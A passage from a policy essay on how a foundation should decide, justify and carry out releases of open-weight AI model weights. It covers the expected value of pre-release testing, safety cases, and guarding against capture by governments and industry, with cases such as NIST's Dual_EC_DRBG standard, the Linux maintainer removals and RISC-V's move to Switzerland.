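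### What a month of testing is worth

Delay also forgoes benefits, and a simple calculation can show when it is worthwhile. Suppose a foundation expects somebody else to publish equivalent weights in five months. Releasing its own model earlier would bring 10 units of benefit a month. The expected harm is either 4 or 20 units a month, with equal odds, and nobody yet knows which. Once the equivalent weights are public, the foundation's release would add no further benefit or harm.

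If the foundation releases the model now, the average harm is 12 units a month, for a net loss of 2 a month, or 10 in total. If it never releases early, it neither gains nor loses anything.

Now suppose a month of testing would reveal the true level of harm, leaving four months. If the harm is low, the foundation releases the model and gains 4 × (10 − 4) = 24 units. If the harm is high, it holds the model and gets 0. Each result is equally likely, so testing is worth 12 units on average. Testing turns an expected loss into an expected gain because the foundation releases the model only if the harm is low.

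Real tests are sometimes wrong, so suppose this one gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether harm is low or high. There is a 40% chance that the model has low harm and passes, which contributes 0.4 × 24 = 9.6 units. There is a 10% chance that it has high harm and passes by mistake. The foundation then loses 4 × (20 − 10) = 40 units, which contributes −4. If the model fails the test, the foundation holds it and gets 0. The total is 5.6 units, less than half the value of a perfect test.

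| How often the test is right | Expected value of testing and following the result |
|---|---|
| 100% | 12 |
| 90% | 8.8 |
| 80% | 5.6 |
| 70% | 2.4 |
| 62.5% | 0 |
| 50% | −4 |

Below 62.5%, the foundation would do better to ignore the test and hold the model. A poor test can be worse than no test if it makes the board confident enough to publish.

A test's value also depends on which mistakes it makes. A strict test that misses 5% of high-harm models and wrongly fails 30% of low-harm ones is worth 7.4 units. A lenient test that misses 30% of high-harm models and wrongly fails 5% of low-harm ones is worth only 5.4, because publishing a high-harm model loses 40 units, while holding back a low-harm one loses 24. The public body should therefore ask for both error rates, since a single accuracy figure doesn't show the difference.

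A second month of testing would leave only three months to benefit. It would be better than stopping after the one-month test, which is right 80% of the time, only if it raised the accuracy above about 86%. If the one-month test were right 90% of the time, even a perfect two-month test would be worth 9 units, just 0.2 more.

Limited access reduces the benefits lost by waiting. If selected users gained 3 units during the month of testing and caused 1 unit of harm, the value of every test in the table would rise by 2.

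All these results assume that equivalent weights will appear in five months. A perfect one-month test is worth 21 units if they will appear in eight months, but only 3 if they will appear in two, when a competitor may also publish before the testers have finished. The foundation should update this estimate during testing, because a competitor's release can make further delay pointless.

The calculation also assumes that harm ends once equivalent weights appear, but it may continue if an early user steals data or collects exploits for later. If a mistaken release did 80 units of harm instead of 40, the test would need to be right about 77% of the time to be worth following. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but writing them down shows where board members disagree. One may doubt the test while another thinks rivals are further behind, and the foundation can investigate each question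 separately.

### Making the decision and explaining it

The board should use its voting rules to choose among at least three proposals: publish the weights, continue or widen limited access, or hold the model until a stated review date. Staff can make the evidence easier to challenge by presenting it as a safety case, which states a precise claim and connects it to evidence through explicit arguments. The UK's AI Security Institute has developed this method.

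For example, the main claim might be that publishing a model would not materially help people attack company networks. It might rest on three smaller claims: the model is no better at such attacks than a named open model, $10,000 of fine-tuning does not change that, and the testers would have noticed a significant difference. A government expert who doubts the third claim can ask for more tests without disputing the other two.

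A foundation can delay a release without refusing it permanently. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open language model since 2019, citing safety, and released gpt-oss the following month. *Beyond the Binary*, published during the delay, described the postponement as a possible precedent for testing open models before release, but noted that the process was voluntary and had no outside oversight. A foundation can provide that oversight by publishing its reasons for waiting.

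The reasons should include the model version, the models it was compared with in the tests, the testers, their main results, the remaining uncertainties and the objections the board rejected. The board should also say what would have led to a different decision, because if it can't, it probably had no real criteria.

Secret evidence makes this harder. Under the American review, the government shares results with developers only "as appropriate" and has no deadline for responding, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Developers also have little chance to challenge a finding that theirs is a frontier model. If a government warns a foundation about a model but keeps its evidence secret, the other members cannot tell whether the warning reflects a real danger or a national commercial interest.

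The government should provide a summary that every board member can read, even if it leaves out the method of attack. The board could also let an expert with security clearance from another member state check the underlying evidence. If neither is possible, the warning may justify a short delay while the foundation runs its own test, but not an indefinite hold. UK AISI and CAISI showed with Kimi K3 that government testers can publish useful results about hacking without publishing instructions. Moonshot then released the weights and a technical report, according to TechInformed. Moonshot had no duty to respond to the assessment first, so a foundation's rules should require a response before release.

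### Publishing the weights

Before publication, the staff should confirm that the files are the same ones the testers examined. They can do this with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. Publishing the hash also lets users check their copies. The staff should then scan the files for hidden malicious code. Hugging Face uses a scanner called Guardian, which has helped find weaknesses in thousands of open models.

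The documentation should describe the model's known faults and the conditions under which its safeguards fail, without explaining how to carry out an attack. National cybersecurity agencies should receive the documentation a few days early so that they can prepare advice. The foundation can add licence terms against misuse, but it shouldn't count them as a safeguard. Chinese researchers reportedly adapted Meta's Llama for military use although its licence prohibited this.

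### What remains possible after release

If somebody discovers a serious danger after publication, the foundation can still reduce the damage in four ways.

The foundation can issue a warning, which should name the particular program the model can reliably exploit, so that the program's users know what to repair, rather than say only that "this model may pose cybersecurity risks." If no repair is available yet, the foundation should inform the program's developers and the relevant public agencies first, because a public notice would also show attackers where to look.

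The foundation can ask hosting sites to remove the weights. This works best in the first hours, before many people have downloaded them, and probably works better for very large models, since few people will store and share a model of Kimi K3's size. Removal makes casual access harder but does little about a well-equipped group that already has a copy. It also cuts off defenders and researchers, so the foundation should offer them access through a monitored service.

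The foundation can publish a safer successor. Ordinary users will switch if the new model is also cheaper or better at their work, and companies that host the old one may then withdraw it. Since attackers have no reason to switch, the successor mainly prevents accidents and casual misuse. The foundation must test the successor as carefully as the first model, because the improvements that attract users may create new dangers.

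Finally, it can collect incident reports from victims, hosting companies and investigators. Public bodies are particularly useful because they can combine police and intelligence information with what companies report. *Beyond the Binary* recommends national teams that track AI-assisted attacks, with reports in a format other countries can use. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* adds that security agencies should pass what they learn to the institutes that test models.

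Each report should record which model the attacker used, how investigators know, what the model contributed, and whether another available model could have done the same. The foundation can use the last answer to check its original assessment of marginal risk. If attackers repeatedly choose its model over others that the testers considered equivalent, the tests probably missed something, and the foundation should correct them before testing the model's successor.

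## Guarding against pressure from governments

A foundation can follow a careful release procedure and still reach the decision that one government wanted. The government might want a model published because its agencies need it, withheld because it competes with a national company, or altered before release. Some pressure is normal in any body with government members. It becomes capture when, over the long term, it leads the foundation to serve one government's interests instead of the foundation's stated purpose.

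### Four ways a state can bend a decision

A government can influence a release through a delegate or seconded expert, even one with few votes, if the rest of the board relies on that person for technical advice. The delegate or expert can propose which tests to run, supply evidence that nobody else can check, or keep asking for more time.

Governments can also put pressure on a foundation through funding. If one government pays most of the foundation's costs, staff may think about the next grant even when officials don't mention it.

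A state also has legal power over organisations on its territory. It can forbid them to deal with certain people, demand documents, or require its approval for changes to their charter, as China's industry ministry does with OpenAtom. Its law normally covers the staff, servers and companies in the country even if the foundation is legally based elsewhere.

Finally, a state may have its own interests as a buyer or owner of AI, or through its security services. A buyer may push for publication, and it can also punish a developer. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026), an opinion paper, recounts that in February 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and excluded it from government contracts, a decision the company challenged in court. A state that owns part of an AI company may want to delay a free competitor. An intelligence agency might oppose the release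 of a model that finds software flaws because the agency is exploiting some of those flaws.

### How the NSA shaped a NIST standard

Encryption depends on secret keys, which computers make from numbers that nobody else should be able to predict. In 2006 NIST, the American standards agency, published a standard with four methods for generating such numbers. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications but also intercepts foreign ones.

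The method uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, and the NSA supplied both. If someone picks the points at random, the method has no known backdoor. But they could instead pick Q and a secret number d, and publish dQ as P. At each step, the generator takes its hidden internal number, s, and calculates sQ, then outputs most of its digits. It then calculates sP to get its next internal number. Anyone who knows d can multiply the output point by d to get d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, and then predict everything the generator produces afterwards.

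The output leaves out some bits, so the attacker has to guess them. One version of the generator dropped 16 of 256 bits, which left at most 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 possibilities, and a computer can try that many quickly.

Researchers pointed out the possible backdoor in 2005, and others showed in 2006 that the output was slightly biased. In the official review, the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten wrote that either problem should have disqualified the method. Dropping more digits would have removed the bias and made the backdoor impractical, but the NSA said this was unnecessary and NIST accepted that. NIST told the reviewers that the Defense Department was already using the method and that a backdoor had seemed unlikely.

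The standard let users generate their own points in a way others could check, but products seeking NIST's certification had to include the NSA's points. More than 50 certified components included the method.

In September 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, suggested that the NSA had planted a backdoor. NIST immediately advised against using the method. The following April it removed the method from the draft of a revised standard, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence (NIST, 2014). It completed the revision in June 2015. Felten thought it "highly likely" that the backdoor existed, but also that NIST had acted in good faith.

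*Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015), NIST's own account, gives four causes of the Dual EC DRBG failure, none of which required the NSA to outvote anyone. NIST relied on the NSA for mathematical expertise it lacked. The editing committee ignored or played down outside criticism. The method had a champion on that committee, who wanted existing products to comply with the standard. NIST also kept poor records.

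A NIST employee told the reviewers that NIST had asked whether it thought a method had a backdoor, when it should have asked whether to include a method that could have one. A foundation's board can similarly ask whether its decision about a release would still make sense if a government agency's advice were wrong or self-interested. If not, someone else needs to check the advice.

The comparison has limits because NIST belongs to the same government as the NSA and is legally required to consult it, whereas an independent foundation is freer to refuse. The case also concerned the content of a standard, so it is better evidence about an agency that contributes training data or code than about one that votes on a release.

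### Why Linux removed Russian maintainers

Linux kernel maintainers each look after one part of the code and review changes that others propose. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer, removed several maintainers from the official list because of "various compliance requirements". The Insider's *11 Russians removed from Linux kernel software development project* gives the number as 11. They could return if they provided "sufficient documentation", but the notice did not specify what that meant. On the developers' mailing list, Wunner (2024) quoted another maintainer who called it "very vague".

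Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, refused to reverse the change. Torvalds (2024) blamed Russian trolls for many of the complaints and wrote that the requirements were "not just a US thing". A day later Bottomley (2024), another kernel developer, apologised to one of the removed maintainers and summarised the legal advice, which was that people could not be listed as maintainers if their employer was on the US Treasury's sanctions list, or if a company on that list owned or controlled their employer. Linux's infrastructure and many of its maintainers were in the United States, so the project could not ignore American law. At least one of those removed was listed as a maintainer again by early November.

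Sanctions rules are hard to apply. The Linux Foundation's *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025) explains that people can break them unknowingly, and that they can cover whole governments, such as Venezuela's, that do not appear on the sanctions list. The Treasury had issued no clear guidance for open source. The foundation advised developers that they could generally accept unsolicited code from a sanctioned company, but should not discuss improvements with its staff, because that might count as providing a service.

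If the United States imposed sanctions on a member government, an American model foundation might have to stop sending it test results and exclude it from votes within days. On a nine-vote board that needs seven votes for a release, excluding one member would let two opponents block a proposal instead of three. Lowering the threshold in proportion to the remaining votes would not help, because seven-ninths of eight is about 6.2, which rounds up to seven.

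There is no public evidence that the US government asked for the removals, and the developers appear to have acted on their lawyers' reading of existing rules. The sanctions did not determine what Linux released, so the case is evidence only about who can take part in a project and how badly people react to a vague explanation. Linux could reinstate a maintainer two weeks later, but if a foundation wrongly excludes a member from a release vote, it cannot rerun the vote once the weights are public.

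### What RISC-V gained by moving to Switzerland

RISC-V is an open specification for how software controls a processor, which any company can use to design chips. The RISC-V Foundation, an American non-profit, began managing it in 2015. In December 2018 the foundation first mentioned plans to leave the United States, because members feared that political disputes would interrupt their access. The Elec reported that the foundation's board approved the move unanimously. In March 2020 the foundation became RISC-V International, a Swiss association. RISC-V International's *History of RISC-V* stresses that the United States had not restricted the foundation's work, and that the move was meant to reduce uncertainty, not to get around existing rules.

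CSIS's *Sustaining Standards Leadership* reports that membership grew from 236 in 2019 to more than 4,600 in 2025. The move may have helped, but the organisation made membership more inclusive at the same time.

According to the American research centre CSET, the US government can no longer legally stop the organisation from publishing specifications or working with Chinese companies, but it can still restrict the American companies and people who take part.

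American politicians remained interested in RISC-V, and in November 2023 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2023) called for urgent action on China's involvement in it. The Commerce Department answered that it was reviewing the risks but had to avoid harming American companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *US investigates China's access to RISC-V*.

In September 2025 Senator Mark Warner listed the relocation itself as a cause for concern. He wrote that Chinese companies held nearly half the board seats (Warner, 2025), although CSIS describes a board split among the United States, China and Europe, with the Americans slightly ahead. He asked the department to consider applying its export powers to American companies' contributions to projects that blacklisted Chinese companies help govern. His letter also named the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees software that developers use to build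 AI models.

A model foundation could move too, but not in the middle of a dispute over a release. RISC-V registered in Switzerland about 15 months after first mentioning the idea, while the second grant clause suggested earlier allows 120 days for a release decision. The specifications RISC-V managed were already public, so it had nothing secret to take across a border, but a foundation with unpublished weights might need an export licence from the government it wanted to leave.

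### What came of China's talks with AI companies

On 7 July 2026 Reuters, citing three unnamed people, reported that China's commerce ministry had spent the previous month talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's best models. Quartz (2026), summarising the report, said the talks covered closed and open-weight models, including unreleased ones, but that there was no timetable and action was not certain. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) interpreted the talks as an attempt to gain the kind of control Washington already had over models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

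The draft export rules that followed in October were milder than these reports had suggested. Moonshot, which Reuters did not name among the participants, published the weights of two leading models after the talks became public.

The talks are therefore not evidence that China stopped a release. But the ministry was discussing limits with developers months before it published a draft, and a foreign foundation waiting for one of their models might have noticed only repeated delays. A foundation can ask a partner company to agree to disclose any official contact that affects a release, as far as the law allows, though some countries may not allow much disclosure.

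### When a government owns part of a competitor

In June 2026 President Trump confirmed that his administration was considering a plan to give the American public a share in AI companies (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the government 5% of its shares. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) valued the stake at $42.6 billion, based on a company value of $852 billion, and added that the plan might need an act of Congress. No agreement appears to have been reached by early December.

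Stan (2026) points out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that the U.S. government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM. It also holds a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto plant closures and certain other decisions, so a small stake can give a government considerable control.

Suppose a government owns 5% of a company worth $852 billion, and a foundation wants to publish a free model that competes with the company's product. If the release reduced the company's value by 2%, or about $17 billion, the government would lose roughly $850 million. The government might also be testing the model, advising the foundation or holding a blocking vote. Its officials could sincerely believe that the model was dangerous, but no one, including them, could be sure how much the shares had affected their judgement.

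Owning shares in closed-model developers mostly gives a government a reason to oppose the release of an open model, while tax revenue gives it reasons both for and against. The US federal government takes 21% of corporate profits, far more than a 5% shareholder would receive, but it also taxes all the companies that would save money by using an open model.

Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, describes a reported OpenAI plan for every leading AI company to give the US government a 5% stake. Equal stakes might stop the government from favouring one company over another, but they would not protect a non-profit foundation, which has no shares to give.

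A state that owns part of a competing developer should be able to submit evidence about a release but not vote on it. The abstention rules suggested earlier apply only to an official's own agency, so they would not cover shares held by another ministry or a sovereign wealth fund. The by-laws should count shares held by any part of the state. The foundation could lose the votes of several of the countries with the most AI expertise, but it could still use their testers.

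### Why excluding governments would not solve the problem

A foundation that keeps governments out is still subject to the law, and it may learn of a government's objections later than it would with government members. US sanctions affected who maintained the Linux kernel even though the US government had no seat in the project. RISC-V International says it has never received money from any government, yet it still faces American threats of restrictions.

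Governments also have a duty to protect people, and a board should hear what their security agencies know before it publishes a model. The NSA's record shows why the board should check such advice instead of always following or always refusing it. Felten credits the agency with strengthening part of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an early American encryption standard, and with correcting a later algorithm. But the NSA also argued for shortening DES keys from 64 bits to 56, and Felten knew of no technical justification for that. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the change made searching through all of them 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 times easier.

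A seat at a foundation gives a government earlier access to secret results and more opportunities to apply pressure, which is a reason to attach conditions to membership.

### Safeguards and their costs

A foundation with several government members depends less on any one of them, and an official from one country can question another's claims. But decisions take longer, and sanctions or export rules may stop some members from working with others. Several governments may also repeat a warning that came from a single agency, so the board should ask where each government got its information before treating their agreement as independent confirmation.

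Published government advice should name the agencies behind it. NIST used to mention some NSA co-authors only in the acknowledgements. After the scandal, it promised to name them as authors, identify every NSA contribution and answer public comments publicly. Agencies may respond by sharing less or making their real arguments in private, and Kelsey admitted that NIST was still working out how to record informal comments. Kelsey also thought such changes were mostly not enough without more independent expertise. A model foundation would therefore need to pay for testers who can disagree with an intelligence agency.

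Classified objections need a reviewer and a deadline. Under a 1989 agreement, if NIST and the NSA still disagreed about a proposed technique after 60 days, either could refer the matter to the secretaries of defense and commerce. NIST could not act until the dispute was resolved, and the agreement set no final deadline, so the arrangement could have worked as a veto. A 2010 version dropped it. A foundation could let a classified objection delay a release for 30 days. For a longer delay, the outside expert suggested earlier, who would have security clearance, would have to confirm the objection.

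The expert should report publicly whether the evidence exists, whether it concerns this particular model, and whether other open models already pose the same danger. In the 2014 review of NIST, which used a similar method, the outside specialists had to wait for lawyers and the NSA to clear documents for release, but members of the supervising subcommittee could see the originals because they had a special government status. However, the government making the objection usually also decides who gets clearance, so each member state should agree in advance on a few acceptable reviewers from outside its own agencies.

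A cap on any one state's share of funding weakens its threat to leave, but it can also shrink the budget. Suppose one government offers a foundation €12 million a year and all the others together offer €8 million. If no state may provide more than 30% of the budget, the large donor can give only about €3.4 million, and the budget falls from €20 million to €11.4 million. The foundation could accept more if the donor paid several years' funding in advance and could not take it back. The cap should include computing time and gifts from state-owned companies, or a government could easily get around it.

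A relocation plan should name a second country, include draft statutes and state which events would trigger a move, such as an order to hand over unpublished weights. The foundation should get any export permission it needs early and keep an encrypted copy of the weights in the second country. The split key described earlier has five pieces, any four of which unlock the file. A government that can command two holders can keep the file locked, and one that can command four can open it, so no state should have legal power over more than one holder.

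This plan requires legal fees and gives thieves a second site to attack. The new host country will also have its own laws, and the Linux Foundation lists Switzerland among the countries with sanctions programmes. Moving may look like evasion, as it did to Warner, so the foundation should publish the plan while it is on good terms with its current host.

### Warning signs

An outsider cannot see private pressure, but can compare a foundation's accounts, votes, membership lists and published reasons over time.

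| What an outsider can see | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One state's share of the budget keeps rising, or the foundation stops publishing the shares | The foundation cannot afford to disagree | Another donor left and the foundation is looking for a replacement |
| The board holds a model for unspecified "security" or "compliance" reasons | A government gave an order or a warning that nobody checked | Lawyers advised silence for a few days |
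| A member or developer disappears from the official list | Sanctions or political pressure | They changed jobs |
| Test reports stop naming their authors | An agency is writing the evidence | Staff fear harassment |
| Release dates move to fit a summit, an election or a public contract | Officials are setting the timetable | The tests took longer than planned |
| A state with shares in a rival developer votes on a release | Its financial interest may affect the result | The by-laws do not cover the state's shares |
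| The board always sides with the same government | The other members have stopped exercising judgement | That government gives good advice |

Capture is slow to detect from voting records because a model foundation makes few release decisions. If an independent board would agree with a particular government 80% of the time, it would still have about a 33% chance (0.8<sup>5</sup>) of agreeing five times in a row. Twelve agreements in a row would be much more suspicious because the chance is only about 7%, but a foundation that releases two models a year would take six years to reach twelve. An observer should first look for changes in funding and in the quality of published reasons, which can show up after a single decision.

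## Guarding against industry influence on public representatives

A company can also steer a foundation through the officials who are supposed to represent the public in it. An official may need the company's engineers to explain a model, hope to work for the company later, or come to share its staff's view of a release. Scholars have long studied this problem in regulatory agencies, where they call it regulatory capture.

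### What counts as capture

In a 1971 paper, the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Existing airlines, for example, gain if a regulator refuses to license new ones. Stigler later recommended finding out who gains from a rule and inferring its purpose from that.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, consider this standard too loose. Every rule benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for winners will almost certainly find some. They ask for three things before anyone claims that capture has occurred:

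1. An account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Few alleged cases of regulatory capture are supported by strong evidence. Scholars often cite as evidence an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president that the new railroad regulator should be kept because it could be made useful to the industry. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows what Olney expected, not what the regulator did.

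They also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it entirely. A delegate who leans towards a company may still be worth having on a foundation's board if, for instance, the delegate gets the board to pay for outside tests. In that case, the remedy is to reduce the company's influence while keeping the public seat.

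Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that the laws a legislature has passed can serve as a measure of the public interest. For a foundation, the measure can be its stated purpose and the release criteria it set before testing.

Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring proof of intent will miss some real cases, because they think false diagnoses are more common. That standard is sensible for accusing a delegate but too demanding for deciding whether to take precautions, since the proof may emerge years after the foundation has published the weights.

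### What AI policy experts reported

The most detailed study of capture in AI policy is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. They held 17 interviews in January and February of that year, mostly with American researchers and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups. One interviewee worked in Congress and another used to, and four were based in Europe. The team did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

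Agenda-setting, or steering what policymakers discuss and how they frame it, came up as important in 15 interviews. Advocacy such as lobbying came up in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in nine. Most interviewees feared that industry would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which was Stigler's main concern. One interviewee described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act through a broad exemption for open source. Most did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy.

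These numbers measure how many experts considered a channel important, not how much it changed policy. The table may have prompted some answers, the sample was not random, and the study lacks the companies' perspective. The interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they would probably disagree about the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test. The study covers governments, and its findings apply to foundations only by analogy.

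Later evidence is mixed. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. Universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length. This is the opposite of what one would expect if companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material, and Tran and colleagues found little sign of capture through public comments alone. However, companies that can make their case in private may not need to put much in a public comment.

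*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies 27 known methods of corporate influence in news articles about large AI events. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* compares these methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The paper is good evidence that companies try to influence policy, but news coverage favours conflict and rarely shows whether an attempt changed a decision.

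Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of American lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them. By February 2026, one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI, according to a Public Citizen report cited in *The Closing Window* (2026).

### How influence reaches a foundation's public members

A public delegate usually knows less about a model than the people who built it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to companies that have the expertise but also a stake in the outcome. In a foundation, a developer's engineer might tell the delegate that a worrying test result is an artefact of the test. The engineer may be right, but a delegate with nobody else to ask has to take the company's word for it.

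The prospect of an industry job can influence an official even if no company has made an offer. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees expected companies to compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules, because of their contacts. Two others brought up Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted Mistral. An official on a foundation's board might avoid antagonising a company that could later hire them.

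A company can also set the agenda by writing the first draft of a document. If its staff choose the benchmarks, the models used for comparison and the threshold for serious harm, they may largely determine the result before any public member sees the draft. A former congressional staffer told the researchers that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where officials are at a disadvantage. For example, a delegate can spend a whole meeting discussing how to score a hacking test without asking who needs the model released that month.

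Large companies can also gain influence through paid membership. Two interviewees thought that the biggest companies have more control over trade associations, whose positions then look like an industry consensus. The same can happen in a foundation that sells seats. Donations can create a tie even without a seat. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, report that Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. If a model foundation depended on grants from such a fund, its income could fall with the developer's share price.

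Computing power may be the strongest source of influence because a foundation needs it at particular moments. Suppose tests reveal a danger and the developers need 300,000 chip-hours to retrain the model, which would cost $600,000 at the price of $2 an hour used earlier. If the member that lends the chips wants an early release, it can say it needs them back. The public delegates then have to choose between releasing the model as it is and holding it back with no means of fixing it. One interviewee saw a milder version of this in universities, where researchers who rely on a company's computers tend to do work useful to the company.

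### How companies divided over open weights in 2026

On 24 July 2026 a group of technology companies and organisations published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that open weights also strengthen competition, give customers more control and help defend against cyberattacks. They asked policymakers to expand access to computing, pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid premature restrictions.

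Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 signatories that day and noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing. Soon afterwards, Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32 signatories, including OpenAI. By August the list had more than 250 names, including Google and Amazon but not Anthropic.

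The table shows how open weights affect some of these organisations' businesses. Much of it comes from *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

| Organisation | Position on the letter | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Signed at once | Sells chips to people who run open models, and plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight AI |
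| Microsoft | Signed at once | Rents out computers that run open models, but also owns a large share of OpenAI |
| Meta | Signed at once | Free models make it harder for rivals to charge for theirs |
| Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator | Signed at once | Invest in start-ups that cannot afford to train large models |
| OpenAI | Signed soon afterwards | Earns money from closed models, but has also published open ones |
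| Google | Signed later | Sells closed models and also publishes open ones |
| Anthropic | Not on the August list | Sells access to closed models |

The article attributed OpenAI's silence to its need to protect income from closed models before selling shares to the public. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* then reported that OpenAI had signed. OpenAI's interests had not changed in a day, so they were a poor guide to its position. Similarly, Anthropic's absence from the letter does not prove that it wants restrictions.

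Companies continued to campaign for access to open models. On 27 July, *More than 30 companies form open-source AI alliance* (Kelley, 2026) reported the creation of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which aims to build industry support for keeping that access. In early December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve it, arguing that open-weight models lower costs across many industries, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026).

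Industry influence can therefore bias a public representative towards release. A chip company might lend computing power, supply the technical adviser and fund the conference where the delegate hears that open models are safe. Influence can also bias a representative towards restriction. A delegate who hears mainly from developers of closed models might keep asking for tests until a free competing model is out of date. Other groups may also want restrictions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists education, health care, finance, law and the media among the established interests that AI could threaten.

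Foundations have their own interests. The Linux Foundation, Mozilla and the non-profit developer EleutherAI all signed the letter. An official on the board of such an organisation would hear the case for openness from its staff as well as from companies, and should look for informed critics elsewhere.

Large companies are on both sides, so almost any release decision will please one of them, and an official who agrees with a company is not necessarily under its influence. For instance, the letter's argument about defenders has some support from the Hugging Face break-in, where investigators turned to an open model after closed ones refused to help. A better check for influence is whether the official applies the same criteria to a model whose release would hurt that company.

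### Applying the test to the American exemption

The White House's decision to leave American open-weight models out of its voluntary review is a useful case because the dates, the companies' letter and the reported terms are public, although the framework itself is not.

The executive order behind the review asks companies to let the government assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The order's aim is the obvious measure of the public interest, and exempting a model because of its licence works against that aim. The exemption is easier to defend if the public interest also includes competition. Both views of the public interest are reasonable, and the result of the test depends partly on which one a person accepts.

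According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the framework that officials showed companies on 4 August covered only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. It is unclear whether this was a change in policy, because no draft is public that would show whether open models were once included. Xinhua's sources also said that open models might face review later if their abilities jumped. Within ten days, the White House was reportedly preparing to narrow the exemption for open models, which a fully captured government would have had little reason to do.

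It is also uncertain how much the companies influenced the exemption. The letter, which appeared 11 days before the framework, shows that its signatories wanted light treatment for open weights, but it does not mention the review. Dahlkamp and colleagues linked the news to a White House meeting with leading technology companies. Officials presented the exemption at that meeting, so any influence on the exemption probably came earlier. The exemption also did not benefit the whole industry. Xinhua's sources expected models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to face review, while companies that publish open weights would avoid it.

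The record therefore shows that some companies had a motive and an opportunity, but it does not establish capture. The missing evidence includes the framework's text, the drafts from June and July, a list of officials' meetings with companies, and the security agencies' advice on open models. If a July draft covered open models and officials removed them at a company's request, against the agencies' advice, the case for capture would be strong. If a June draft already contained the exemption, the letter could not have caused it.

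A foundation can make this kind of check much easier by keeping each draft of its release criteria and recording who proposed each change.

### What each safeguard costs

Public delegates need technical advice from evaluators who take no money from interested companies, so the state should pay the evaluators' salaries. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described companies funding technical posts inside government, which may help officials understand AI but can also affect what they discuss. Companies can still hire the state's evaluators away. Five evaluators at €150,000 each, including overheads, would cost €750,000 a year, even in years when the foundation has nothing to test. Computing can cost much less, since the fine-tuning test described earlier cost $10,000. Small countries could share a team.

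**Disclosure of meetings.** Before voting on a release, delegates should publish a list of their contacts with companies that have a stake in it, including developers of rival models, so that outsiders can look for imbalance. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees cited a count in which 77% of the registered AI meetings held by senior European Commission members in 2023 were with industry. Keeping the list takes time, and companies may become less frank about flaws in their models. The foundation can delay publishing security details but should still name the participants. Disclosure is a weak safeguard by itself, as most of the interviewees recognised. Lobbyists can talk to delegates over dinner instead, or send somebody who does not have to register.

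Delegates could agree to wait 12 months after leaving before working for a company with a stake in the foundation's releases. This removes the most immediate temptation, but it may also discourage good candidates, since specialists can earn far more in industry. If the ministry pays half of a €120,000 salary during the wait, each departure costs it €60,000. Employment law in some countries may also limit such agreements. Similarly, an official who has just left a developer should not handle that company's model for a year, although this means losing the advice of someone who knows it well.

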